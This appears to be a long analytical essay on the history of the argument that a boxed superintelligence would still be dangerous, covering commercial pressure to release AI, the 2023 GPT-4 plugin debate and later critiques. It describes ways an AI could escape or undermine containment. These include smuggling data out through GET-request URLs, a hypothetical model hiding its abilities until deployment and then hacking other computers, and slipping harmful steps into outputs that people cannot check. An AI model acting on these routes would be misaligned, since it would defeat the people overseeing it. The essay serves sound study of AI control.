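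The pressure to release AI begins with ordinary automation. Once a machine does a job about as well as a person and costs less, employers have a reason to switch. The remaining jobs need more flexibility than narrow AI has, so general AI becomes more valuable. Checking an AI's answers is also a job, and although this isn't explicit in the survey, the AI's owner can save money by eliminating that job too.

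Financial markets also demand speed. High-frequency trading programs decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Investors who trade on longer timescales also gain by acting before their competitors. And because market prices reflect many kinds of knowledge, a trading program that understands more of the world should do better. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, with little chance for anyone to vet the decisions.

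Their other main example was weapons. The US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a person must order a robot to attack, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can intervene. The operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. In a Polish translation of a later book chapter, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), Sotala adds Sparrow's reasons for autonomy other than speed. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam and which rules out some underwater missions. Its pilots are also expensive, and boredom contributes to their accidents.

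From such examples, Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that autonomous systems would increasingly dominate any broad field where the stakes were high and people had to act quickly against opponents. Anyone whose rivals had already handed over control might have little choice but to do the same. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would favour machines without safety rules, but he did not apply the argument to isolation.

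Owners have a reason to hold back, because a malfunction could ruin them. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, thought this might restrain established companies but would encourage start-ups to take the risk so they could overtake them. The paper's example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, after which other firms continued to trust programs with enormous sums.

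Some invented figures show why they might. Suppose that removing human checks earns a firm an extra $50 million a year but brings a 5% yearly chance of a $440 million loss like Knight's. The expected loss is $22 million a year, so the firm gains $28 million on average. If the same failure would also cost outsiders $2 billion, the total expected cost is $122 million, far more than the $50 million gain. But the firm doesn't pay the outsiders' share, so it still profits from removing the checks.

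One can object that this kind of autonomy is limited, because the owners in these examples give up approval of single decisions but not the power to intervene. Trading firms can keep a switch that stops the program, and no army wants a weapon that might turn on it. This is a good objection for narrow systems, whose safeguards can improve as their freedom grows. It is weaker where events move too fast for the supervisor to judge what the system is doing, as with the missile defences, and weaker still for a superintelligence that knows about the switch.

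The forecast has held up well in its general direction. Companies started with chatbots that mostly answered questions and then turned them into agents. Sotala also wrote in 2016 that the pressure would probably appear first while AI was still "comfortably narrow", and grow as systems became more general. But ChatGPT reached the public as a consumer product, not through a trading desk or an army, and its makers had not kept it in a box and then given in to pressure to release it. The survey gave no date or probability for release, only words like "likely".

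### Escape as one route among several

In the 2016 post, Sotala described a "somewhat common argument" that AI is no threat because people will keep it boxed. This further supports Yudkowsky and Soares's recollection of such sceptics. Sotala answered that an AI might escape, people might release it, or it might end up in control while still boxed.

Sotala's 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* turned these routes into a diagram. The table gives the diagram's branches, as listed in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), and adds a column on what a box that never fails would prevent.

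| Route to acting freely | How it could happen | Would a perfect box prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The AI manipulates people or exploits a technical weakness | Yes |
| Voluntary release | Owners want profit or fear competitors; have criminal or terrorist aims; object to confinement on ethical or philosophical grounds; are desperate; or trust that the AI is too weak to be dangerous or has good values | No |
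| Control from inside the box | People follow its advice as a matter of course | No |

In the last route, the AI gradually comes to make the decisions, although a person still signs them. Sotala and Yampolskiy took the example of APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors, from earlier writers. As doctors came to trust it, they might start to act on its recommendations automatically and find it harder to challenge them. An official who fears blame also has a reason to do whatever the machine advises.

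The links in the diagram are "or" gates, so any one of the lower branches is enough to cause the result above it. Suppose an AI has a 0.1 chance of escaping, a 0.5 chance of being set free by its owners and a 0.2 chance of gaining control from inside. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.64. A perfect box would remove the first route but lower the total only to 0.60. If instead the owners would never release the AI, the total would fall to 0.28, even with the imperfect box.

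These numbers are made up, and the method has a weakness. Every extra branch raises the total, even if there is little evidence for it. Profit is a well-documented motive for releasing an AI. Another of Sotala's cases, a dying person who frees a dangerous AI in the hope of a cure, is possible but much more speculative.

Sotala drew the diagram to answer sceptics who complained that arguments about AI risk needed a series of events to happen in order, including escape from containment, so that blocking any one would prevent the disaster. The diagram shows that blocking the escape is not enough. One of the example scenarios in Sotala's summary requires no escape. Companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more functions to narrow AI systems, and upgrades gradually make some of them general. People know this is risky, but they depend on the systems and make money from them.

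The summary, written by someone inside the field four years before ChatGPT, also contains some evidence for the critics' view. Sotala wrote that most discussion of the risk had used a story in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent and escapes, and that the typical scenario assumed developers who want to keep it strictly under control. This confirms that other writers gave the boxed case a great deal of attention, and that a colleague thought at the time that this was a mistake, but it doesn't show that they forecast isolation.

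### Lukas Gloor's claim and Sotala's reply

When Lukas Gloor published *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* on LessWrong on 10 May 2024, he knew of nobody who had highlighted the release of connected AI for profit. Sotala countered in a comment, citing the 2015 survey and the 2018 chapter, and said that something like this had always been a default scenario.

The reply is right about the commercial pressure. The survey also covers part of another development that Gloor listed as unforeseen, the sudden public alarm after ChatGPT. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's suggestion that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and politicians. Full AGI might then follow faster than governments could negotiate a treaty. The survey also reported their view that regulators would struggle, because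 no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI and the economic benefits are obvious.

Other parts of Gloor's scenario are missing from the older texts. In the survey's examples, a trading firm runs its own program and an army runs its own weapons. Nobody sells one general system to a billion people, and developers have not already made a habit of releasing every new model by the time models become dangerous. Sotala conceded that the earlier scenario lacked this culture of release, because such a culture depends on widely applicable pre-trained models. The survey also doesn't discuss how to make a failed safety test trigger a slowdown across the industry, which Gloor most wished people had worked on sooner. So Gloor was wrong to think that nobody had forecast release for profit, but had some reason to think that nobody had forecast the scenario as a whole.

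Gloor also wrote "highlighted", which means more than "mentioned". The forecast takes up one subsection of a 33-page survey, and the diagram is in chapter 22 of a book. Another commenter, who had bought the book and read a good portion of it without seeing the chapter, joked that this was Sotala's fault for hiding it there. Sotala answered that the chapter was also online and linked from the blog summary. The chapter cites a 2017 paper that Gloor and Sotala wrote together. If a co-author could overlook the forecast, it probably had little influence on what other people prepared for.

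An obscure forecast can show what its authors expected just as well as a famous one, and this one refutes the claim that everyone who worried about boxed AI thought AI would be boxed. But it is poor evidence that the field as a whole foresaw AI's release, and no evidence that anyone prepared for it.

### Refuting a safeguard that nobody will use

In the same reply, Sotala recalled once asking in online comments why anyone bothered to argue that an AI could escape from a box, when financial incentives made its release inevitable and the argument irrelevant. Sotala could not find the comments or remember where they were. The published texts fit this memory but are more moderate. In the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy called release likely, not inevitable, and supported both regulation and research on boxes, which would make little sense if nothing could keep an AI inside one.

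The objection has some force. If developers are going to connect their AI to everything, one can argue directly that a connected AI is dangerous, without first persuading people that an AI could talk its way out of a box. Many people find that escape hard to believe. The a fortiori argument uses the box to strengthen the case for danger, but the box can weaken the case for people who think disaster requires an escape. A sceptic who thinks this and gives escape a one in ten chance will divide the whole risk by ten. This mistake is different from reading the argument as a forecast, because the sceptic need not think that anyone predicted AI would be boxed.

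The argument that companies will release AI for profit can't replace the argument about escape, though. It concerns what developers will do, which is P(B) in the earlier calculation, and not how dangerous the AI will be once it is out. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be harmless can agree that companies will release it and not be alarmed.

Whether people use a safeguard also depends partly on what they believe about it. A town may have never bought sandbags and have no plans to. An engineer who shows that sandbags would not hold back the river can still help, because residents who are about to campaign for sandbags can put their effort elsewhere. If sandbags would have worked, the council's unwillingness to buy them would have been a reason to campaign harder.

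The same applies to AI. One reply to "companies won't isolate it" is that governments should make them. How much that would help depends on whether a box can hold a superintelligence, which is what the escape argument is about. Gloor thought boxing might be irrelevant but still had a use for knowing how well it works, having hoped for a slowdown in which leading laboratories cut new models off from outside networks. A cautious team that isolates its AI also needs to know how far it can trust the box.

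Sotala's objection is therefore right only if nobody relies on the safeguard or could bring it into use, and the audience already accepts that an AI without it is dangerous. Those conditions may hold in some discussions among people who already worried about AI, but they don't hold in an argument with the sceptics in Sotala's 2016 post, who thought a box would keep everyone safe.

### A forecast of release and a recommendation to box

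Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended isolation as a limited precaution and predicted that owners would abandon it. Their survey is the clearest counterexample so far to reading the argument as a forecast of what developers would do.

Yudkowsky had assumed for the sake of argument that people would use a box. Sotala's 2016 post instead assumes that the box would work. It concludes that ways of confining AI would not be enough "even if we knew that those ways worked", because some people would choose not to use them and others would end up obeying the machine inside.

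## The dispute over connecting GPT-4 to the internet, 2023

On 23 March 2023, nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced add-ons that would let the model read the web, run code and use other companies' services (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). At the time, GPT-4 had no information about events after September 2021, and in ChatGPT it could act only by writing to the user. With the plugins, OpenAI began to do roughly what Sotala and Yampolskiy had expected owners to do with their AI.

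The announcement that GPT-4 would be connected to the internet revived the argument about boxing AI. Some people said that safety advocates were surprised, so they must have expected developers to isolate AI. Others said the advocates had argued so well against boxes that nobody tried to use one. Still others claimed that boxing works, so a boxed superintelligence need not be dangerous. Only the first group read the argument that even a boxed superintelligence would be dangerous as a forecast that developers would use boxes.

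### What OpenAI connected

Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, built the first plugins. OpenAI ran two of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter. The browser had internet access but could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it couldn't submit forms. That ruled out most purchases and bookings. OpenAI wrote that this reduced some risks without eliminating them. The code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, stayed in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this made it less useful but called it the right tradeoff to start with.

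OpenAI isolated part of the system, though it is doubtful how much this achieved. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), pointed out the next day that OpenAI had cut the model's code off from the internet for safety while a partnership with Zapier let the same model carry out over 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps. Someone objected that because the model had no goals, giving it real-world controls might be dangerous in the way a self-driving car is, but could never lead to a world takeover. The answer in the thread was that a model without goals can still simulate characters that have them.

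Even a browser that only fetches pages can send information out, because a web address can contain a message. If a model could request any address, 1,000 characters drawn from 64 symbols would carry 6,000 bits, or about 750 characters of plain text, to whoever runs the server. A forum user called throwaway2367 found it funny to imagine Yudkowsky reading that only GET requests were allowed. The user described how an unaligned GPT-5, at least as intelligent as a person, could show only a child's abilities until OpenAI gave it the same plugins. It could then learn from a web search that OpenAI had deployed it, and use GET requests to break into other computers. This scenario is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn in which a product launch replaces the sandbox test.

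*GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, an essay posted soon after the announcement, described direct internet access as seemingly the least safe option. But it argued that the plugins probably added little risk, because outside developers could already connect GPT-4 to anything through its programming interface. The plugins made this easier for people who couldn't code, and could get everyone into bad habits. The essayist had at first missed that OpenAI had also trained the model in when to use a plugin.

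If the essay is right, OpenAI let GPT-4 out of its box gradually, and the plugins were only the most visible step.

### The earlier quarrel over WebGPT

In late 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web and reading what it found. The Decoder traces the browsing plugin to WebGPT. In 2022, people who worried about AI argued over whether the project had been reckless.

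One side argued that an AI smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it. They thought that relying on a box would leave people in a very unstable position, because a single leak from the laboratory could be catastrophic. A critic of WebGPT agreed that relying on a box would be terrifying but thought the leading companies were planning to do so anyway. As evidence, the critic cited OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. OpenAI hoped to use language models to speed up alignment research, and said the models wouldn't need unrestricted internet access for the work.

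Another participant read the plan differently. This participant could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and thought a small minority at DeepMind were. They understood OpenAI's plan as keeping a model offline during training so that it would turn out well, with the option of connecting it afterwards. The critic then explained that much of the objection to WebGPT was about training on the live internet, where a system may learn to act on its own and its mistakes can't be undone.

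The critic thought that OpenAI's plan depended on isolation and that the plan was bad. This belief about what developers would do came from OpenAI's own statement, not from the old argument about boxes. OpenAI had said only what its research assistants would need. Anyone who took that statement as a promise to keep its models offline had a reason to be surprised in March 2023 that did not come from Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

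### What the surprise was about

Some people were surprised. A commenter under *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* had become more optimistic a week earlier, after reading about OpenAI's safety research, and thought the plugins were the exact opposite of what they had come to expect from the company. Another commenter posted a mock history of the boxing debate that ends with AI safety people making the face of Pikachu, a cartoon character whose open-mouthed stare is an internet joke about being shocked by something predictable.

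Surprise shows that someone expected something else, but not what they expected. Someone could have thought for years that companies would connect their AI to everything and still have expected OpenAI to wait longer than nine days. The first commenter was surprised by one company, based on a week-old impression of it. Also, in the mock history, "techno-optimists" propose the box, while Yudkowsky tells them it won't work.

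Sam Harris, a philosopher and podcast host who has warned about superintelligence for years, is the clearest example of someone who did expect AI to be kept isolated. In *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, a 2023 episode of The Diary Of A CEO, he said that people who followed AI safety had always assumed laboratories would become more careful as they got closer to their goal and would build their AI "air-gapped from the internet", with no connection to outside networks. Once Google or Facebook had an impressive system, someone there would have to decide whether to give it access to the stock market or people's medical data. Instead, he said, companies had built their AI in the open, and millions of people were using it before anyone faced that decision.

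This is a forecast, with a setting and a sequence of events, and it was wrong about the systems of 2023. Harris admitted this and called the outcome surprising, although he also thought the commercial incentives made it obvious in hindsight.

Harris didn't believe he had ever talked to anyone like Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the computer scientist Stuart Russell who assumed the world would end up in this position, but he said he would have to check the conversations. But Yudkowsky had written in 1999 that a single isolated computer was "fairly unrealistic" for the first transhuman AI, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a superintelligence would presumably be born into a highly networked world. Harris's account of his own expectation is reliable, but he had apparently heard arguments about boxes and assumed that the people making them shared that expectation.

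Two years later, in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris put this to Yudkowsky directly. He recalled the thought experiments about a genie or an oracle in a box and said that they were "presupposing" laboratories alert enough to the danger to keep everything off the internet. The word is ambiguous, because people can presuppose something only for the sake of argument. But Harris also asked whether Yudkowsky was surprised that this framing belonged to a world we don't live in, which suggests that Harris took the presupposition for a belief.

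Yudkowsky answered that the idea of isolating the AI had come from the people he was arguing with. They used to tell him that a superintelligence was no threat because its makers could put it in a fortress on the moon and blow it up if anything went wrong. This was easy for them to say, since they wouldn't have to pay for the fortress. If he had replied that future developers would train their AIs on internet-connected machines before any safety testing, they would have called that ridiculous, and nobody could have known for sure. So he argued that even careful companies would die, because the AI in the fortress would still be talking to people, whose errors it could exploit.

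That is the a fortiori argument, with his reason for choosing it. He was recalling it more than twenty years later, but his account agrees with what he told Colin Hales in 2002. He didn't tell Harris that he had predicted the carelessness. He said his opponents would have dismissed such a prediction, so he based his case on something else. This was sensible if he wanted to persuade them, but it also means that he can't be credited, on the basis of this argument, with foreseeing what companies did.

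### The forecast that sceptics made

If Yudkowsky is right about his opponents, some of them did forecast that developers would isolate advanced AI. Tegmark told a version of the same story on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2023, three weeks after OpenAI announced the plugins. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a transcript of that part of the conversation, he says that a recent tweet of Yudkowsky's gave him one of his best laughs in a while. As Tegmark retold the joke, people used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers with really strong AI would obviously keep it in a box to study it and never connect it to the internet, but now they were making a chatbot.

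The word "obviously" makes this a confident forecast. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall something similar and call such people Pollyannas. But both accounts come from the sceptics' opponents, and Tegmark was repeating a joke aloud, so neither is a reliable record of anyone's words. In the mailing-list messages of 1998, Brian Atkins described only what a careful corporation could do. It is quite believable that other people went further in conversation, since it is easy to predict confidently that others will be careful. Harris, who was worried about AI, is better evidence that somebody held this expectation than the unnamed sceptics are.

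Tegmark also said that an expectation on his own side had failed. Much technical safety research, he said, had relied on the idea that large language models and other poorly understood systems couldn't reach general AI. On that view, developers would have had to build something more intelligible, which might even have been able to prove itself safe. A critic looking for a mistaken forecast by safety researchers could cite this one without reinterpreting it. The forecast concerned how AI would work internally, and either kind of system could be online or offline.

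### Whether the argument discouraged isolation

In the commenter's mock history, Yudkowsky explains why a box won't hold a dangerous AI, the techno-optimists of the 2020s agree that boxing is hopeless and decide not to bother, and the safety advocates are then shocked. The criticism behind it was serious. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky was right about boxes, but thought OpenAI might have released its plugins a year or two later, or never, if safety advocates had pushed hard for boxing. It seemed strange to the commenter to complain that something hadn't happened "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

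The complaint is about the argument's effects. It can't depend on reading the argument as a forecast, because someone who had predicted that developers would use boxes could hardly be blamed for talking them out of it.

The year before, the commenter had tried to promote a way of boxing AI. Developers would train a general AI on data that says nothing about humans or computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell harmless digital goods that it made, such as games or detailed 3D landscapes with plants and animals. They could wipe its memory as often as they liked and let researchers study it. This would be less profitable than a model that knows about people and uses the internet, but much safer. People worried about AI replied that the plan might delay the danger a little but wouldn't work for the most intelligent systems, which would realize they were in a simulation or hide something harmful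 in the goods. By the commenter's account, a few months later the same people thought the plan sounded reasonable compared with what companies were actually doing.

"No one ever said" is false if taken literally. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that people should certainly design AI in virtual worlds, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended physical controls in all cases. Sotala and Yampolskiy called boxing a first line of defence. Tegmark told Fridman that many safety researchers had warned for years against connecting AI to the internet, and that Russell had long argued against letting it learn about human psychology.

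A milder version of the complaint is harder to answer. During the 2022 disputes, someone had already observed that the community had mostly stopped talking about boxes, so companies felt no pressure to contain anything or to explain how they did it. Someone else disputed this history, replying that people broadly agreed a box couldn't hold an increasingly capable AI for long, but didn't agree on whether it was still worth having for the few months or years it might gain. The same person thought it pretty reasonable to keep AIs off the internet. But this recommendation came with many reservations, and nobody seems to have campaigned for it.

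"A boxed superintelligence would still be dangerous" means that a box is not enough, but it is easy to misread as "a box makes no difference". In the invented figures used earlier, isolation cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.6 to 0.3. The remaining risk is far too high, so the argument holds, but a developer who therefore left the system open would double the risk. If isolation cut the risk only to 0.59, the developer would lose little by skipping it. The argument is equally sound in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one is real.

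The defence of WebGPT, that an AI dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it, came close to this inference. That may be fair for a superintelligence, but it is much less convincing for systems of intermediate capability, which might do real damage with a network connection and very little without one.

Another participant in the 2022 discussions defended imperfect boxes by comparing them to chess handicaps. The program Stockfish would beat the participant a hundred times in a row without its queen, but it usually loses if it gives up both rooks as well. Handicaps add up, so a weaker player can win if the stronger one has enough of them. The participant also thought that a box without easy exits could be the difference between having a fire alarm and not having one, presumably because an AI that has to struggle to get out is more likely to get caught. But unlike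 chess players, who know what a rook is worth and can count the pieces on the board, people who take away a superintelligence's internet access don't know how much they have removed or what it has left.

Some people who worried about AI saw an advantage in releasing weak systems. One reaction to the plugins was that, if companies were going to sell these models anyway, it would be better for them to fail in public while the stakes were low, because everyone would learn how hard they are to steer. A commenter on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* doubted this, because OpenAI already knew as much as the public was likely to learn and was going ahead regardless. The commenter also feared that people would get used to more privacy breaches, manipulation and ransomware. Another commenter compared language models to a sword coated in lead. A child might learn from handling the sword, but the lead damages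 the child's ability to learn. If advanced models weaken people's judgement in a similar way, the public may learn less from open use than the optimists hope.

We can't know whether the box argument changed what OpenAI did, as the mock history's author admitted, but there are reasons to think it changed little. OpenAI wrote that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, which is enough to explain why a company would supply them. It also kept the code interpreter offline even though this made the tool less useful, so its staff had not concluded that isolation was futile. The argument probably had more influence on safety researchers, who had to decide which precautions to study and what to demand from companies. The reception of the censored-data plan is a small example, if the commenter remembered it accurately.

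### The claim that boxing works

In another forum discussion from around the same time, a participant said that boxing had turned out to work and that Yudkowsky was flat wrong. If it were true that boxing worked, this would refute line 1, the claim that a superintelligence with conflicting goals would be dangerous even if its makers isolated it.

The participant was thinking of "simboxing", a proposal by Jacob Cannell to train AI inside a simulation. During training, the developers control everything the AI perceives. The hope is that an AI that has never heard of people or computers won't try to manipulate the people who run its computer.

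Nobody had tried this on a superintelligence, so "turned out to work" was premature. Even if developers can control the input to a weak system, they may not be able to control the input to one that studies its world far more closely than they do. Chalmers had already raised that worry about his own sealed world, and someone similarly asked whether an AI trained on censored data could deduce from the rest of its data that humans and computers exist. The protection also ends when training does. Developers then have to leave the AI where it is or start using its output, which is how the trouble began with Vinge's prisoner.

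Simboxing could still be a good way to study AI systems that are not yet superintelligent. Its main practical drawback is that today's language models learn from human writing, which a simbox keeps out. One supporter called the neglect of simboxing the alignment community's largest failure so far, but conceded that companies would probably resist simboxing because they want the most capable systems they can get.

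The participant who had called Yudkowsky flat wrong later retracted a comment about whether writers on AI risk had argued that general AI would be a huge deal or had merely assumed it, but didn't back down on simboxing. Another person in the discussion wasn't sure what the claim about boxing meant, and guessed that it mainly concerned GPT-4's programming interface and the apps that let the model run code on its own. That guess is about whether anyone is using a box rather than whether a box could hold an AI. It shows how easily "Yudkowsky was wrong about boxing" can be read as a claim about a failed forecast.

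### Garfinkel's list of failed predictions

A review of Yudkowsky's record would be an obvious place to criticize the box argument as a failed forecast. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, published such a review in 2022. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel looked specifically for dramatic and overconfident predictions, and called his own examples cherry-picked.

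Garfinkel made six criticisms of Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement whose AI rewrites itself, and suggested that economic output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, relied too heavily on arguments from a theorem about rational choice, and never publicly acknowledged his mixed record.

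None of the six is about isolation. The word "box" appears in Yudkowsky's phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", but there it refers to a small project working alone.

This absence is fairly good evidence that Garfinkel didn't see the box argument as a prediction. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field, and he wanted examples that made Yudkowsky look bad. But he later explained that he had picked the first examples that came to mind. He also wrote before ChatGPT came out, when a forecast of isolation would not yet have looked so wrong, and he might have added the box argument as a seventh example in 2023.

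It is hard to find other named critics who count the box argument as a failed prediction. Harris comes closest, but he agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger and had made the forecast himself. Gloor complained in 2024 that people had left commercial release out of their scenarios, not that they had predicted it wouldn't happen. The forecast reading therefore seems uncommon in print, at least among named critics. It may be more common in conversation, where people don't have to quote the text they are criticising.

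Critics have a stronger case against Garfinkel's basement example. As he understood it, the small team would need little computing power, and AI would have very little impact on the world before the team's breakthrough. In fact, AI companies have spent enormous sums on computing power, and more than a billion people were using AI before anyone built a superintelligence. Someone who pictures AI being developed in a basement will not think much about customers, whether or not they imagine the AI connected to the internet.

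One response to Garfinkel was that anybody who does original work will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records never made a bold claim. That is a reason to keep reading Yudkowsky's arguments, which Garfinkel had recommended anyway, but it doesn't make the basement scenario a better forecast. Garfinkel's advice was about how far to trust the numbers that came with the arguments.

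## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025: the forecast and the conditional side by side

By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies had been connecting their models to the internet for more than two years. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. On its website, which answers common objections, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* makes two claims under separate headings. The first, "They won't", is about what developers will do, and the second, "It wouldn't work if they did", is the a fortiori argument.

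Nobody can fairly read this text as a forecast that developers will isolate AI, because it opens by denying that they will. But the authors wrote it after the outcome was known, so it can't show what they expected earlier.

### Either claim without the other

| | A box would fail | A box would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't use one | Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Even a law requiring boxes would not be enough. | A law requiring boxes could prevent the disaster. |
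| Developers will use one | Careful companies lose control of their AI anyway. | Boxes keep everyone safe, as the sceptics hoped. |

To support "They won't", Yudkowsky and Soares point to what companies were already doing. Microsoft and Apple were promoting AI that can see people's email, photos and calendars. Developers let models run code, and the limits they set on that code often fail. A 2024 paper they cite found 20 security holes in 11 software frameworks for language models, and 19 of them let someone run code remotely. Models have no internet access of their own during training, but the computers that train them are online.

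"They won't" slightly overstates what AI companies have done, since OpenAI kept its first code interpreter offline. As a forecast, it applies only "absent a radical change of course", which Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for. According to Jakub Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop all research that could lead to superintelligence.

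If every developer disconnected its AI tomorrow, the forecast "They won't" would be false, but the argument that a box wouldn't work would be just as strong. Even if an engineer invented a box that could hold a superintelligence, companies might still refuse to use it because they would lose customers.

Both claims depend on a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A very tight box keeps in most of what customers would pay for, so companies have little reason to use it, while a looser box lets out things that could do harm. Both claims would be much weaker if somebody found a box that was tight and still profitable.

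### Alice's hands

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Its makers hope to get through her miraculous new technology that people couldn't build on their own, so she will almost certainly have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her.

Suppose Alice asks a boxed AI for a cheaper way to make a vaccine and gets a recipe with forty steps. She can follow most of the reasoning. Step 31 calls for an unfamiliar enzyme, and when she leaves it out the yield collapses, so she puts it back. The enzyme also has another effect, which she has no reason to look for. She has not released the AI, and nobody has talked her into anything.

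Alice's case doesn't depend on the AI manipulating anyone, though people often mistake this argument for one about persuasion. Alice can follow every rule, whereas a manipulated gatekeeper breaks them. The two risks also call for different precautions. A second guard might stop the AI from talking its way out, but wouldn't help if neither guard understood the recipe. Allowing Alice to make only what she understands would deal with the enzyme, as long as the AI couldn't talk her out of that rule.

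Yudkowsky had already made both arguments in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects AI to kill everyone. One is that people can't tell whether an AI's output will have good consequences by inspecting it. Another is that a superintelligence could defeat people through manipulation, using methods they wouldn't understand even if they saw them, because people understand their own minds very poorly. He compares this to showing a correct air conditioner design to someone from the thirteenth century, who wouldn't see why cold air comes out because the design relies on physical laws unknown at the time. He concluded that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs". That conclusion is compatible with a box holding a weaker system, and it is separate from whether developers would use a box.

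### Outputs that people can check

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI can use any channel through which it affects the world to do things people don't like, so anyone who makes use of a boxed AI loses the safety of the box. Because the claim is so general, one good counterexample would refute it. An obvious candidate is a mathematical proof, which can be extremely hard to find but easy for a simple program to check line by line.

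Yudkowsky had considered this candidate himself. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue from the mid-2010s, a different Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for flaws. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that it could use the currents in its own circuits to alter the radio signal. She adds three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about its hardware or about people, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob points out that the timing of an answer also carries information, so she controls the timing.

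In the final version, the AI may only produce proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A checking program outputs 1 if a proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees this might work, but says it is now useless.

This setup might work because the AI has so little choice about what comes out. It could hide a message in a proof, but nobody reads the proof. It can't get a 1 for a false theorem unless the checker has a flaw, so it can only withhold a proof it could have given. However many theorems people ask about, withholding proofs can leave them ignorant but can't mislead them, as long as they don't take a 0 to mean that a theorem is false.

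Alice suggests asking the system about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world, but admits that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead. So the system would not be useless, at least to mathematicians, but their progress would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

A bare 1 can have practical uses too. Suppose engineers write the control software for a chemical plant and want to know whether it could ever open two particular valves at once. If the AI proves that the software couldn't, they can rely on that without reading anything the AI wrote. *Provably safe systems* (2023) presents a broader version of this hope. It calls for designs that stay safe even against a hostile AGI, with safety built into the physical, digital and social infrastructure around the AI as well as into the AI itself.

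*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, proposes using a boxed AI to solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak checker tests a much stronger prover by asking it questions. For example, a colour-blind checker can test a prover who says two balls have different colours. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and will pass twenty rounds about once in a million attempts.

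So "safe but useless" is too strong if it means that no safe output could be of use to anyone.

### How far the reply reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that people are building superintelligence to get cures and new machines, not to check theorems. Nobody knows how to write a theorem that means "this drug cures cancer and does no other harm". A proof shows only that something meets its specification, so a program that provably sorts lists correctly might also send copies of them to a stranger if the specification doesn't forbid it.

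Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had raised a similar point against Yudkowsky in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He quoted a commenter's fear that someone would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong, as often happens in cryptography. Yudkowsky agreed in his reply that most of the burden lies in proving the right thing.

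The reply works well for the vaccine, but people also get better at checking things. In 2012 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer. People couldn't even verify that the protein would fold as the AI predicted. Within ten years, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins, so people could check the fold with a tool the boxed AI hadn't made. They still wouldn't know everything the protein would do in a patient.

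Yudkowsky has also argued that a safe box wouldn't stop other people from building something dangerous. *Relevant limited AI*, a companion to the dialogue, accepts that the proof machine may be containable, but says that nobody has a plan to save the world with it and that humanity can't coordinate on building only this kind of AI. *AGI Ruin* says that a sponge would satisfy anyone who just wants an object that does nothing dangerous, but that it wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

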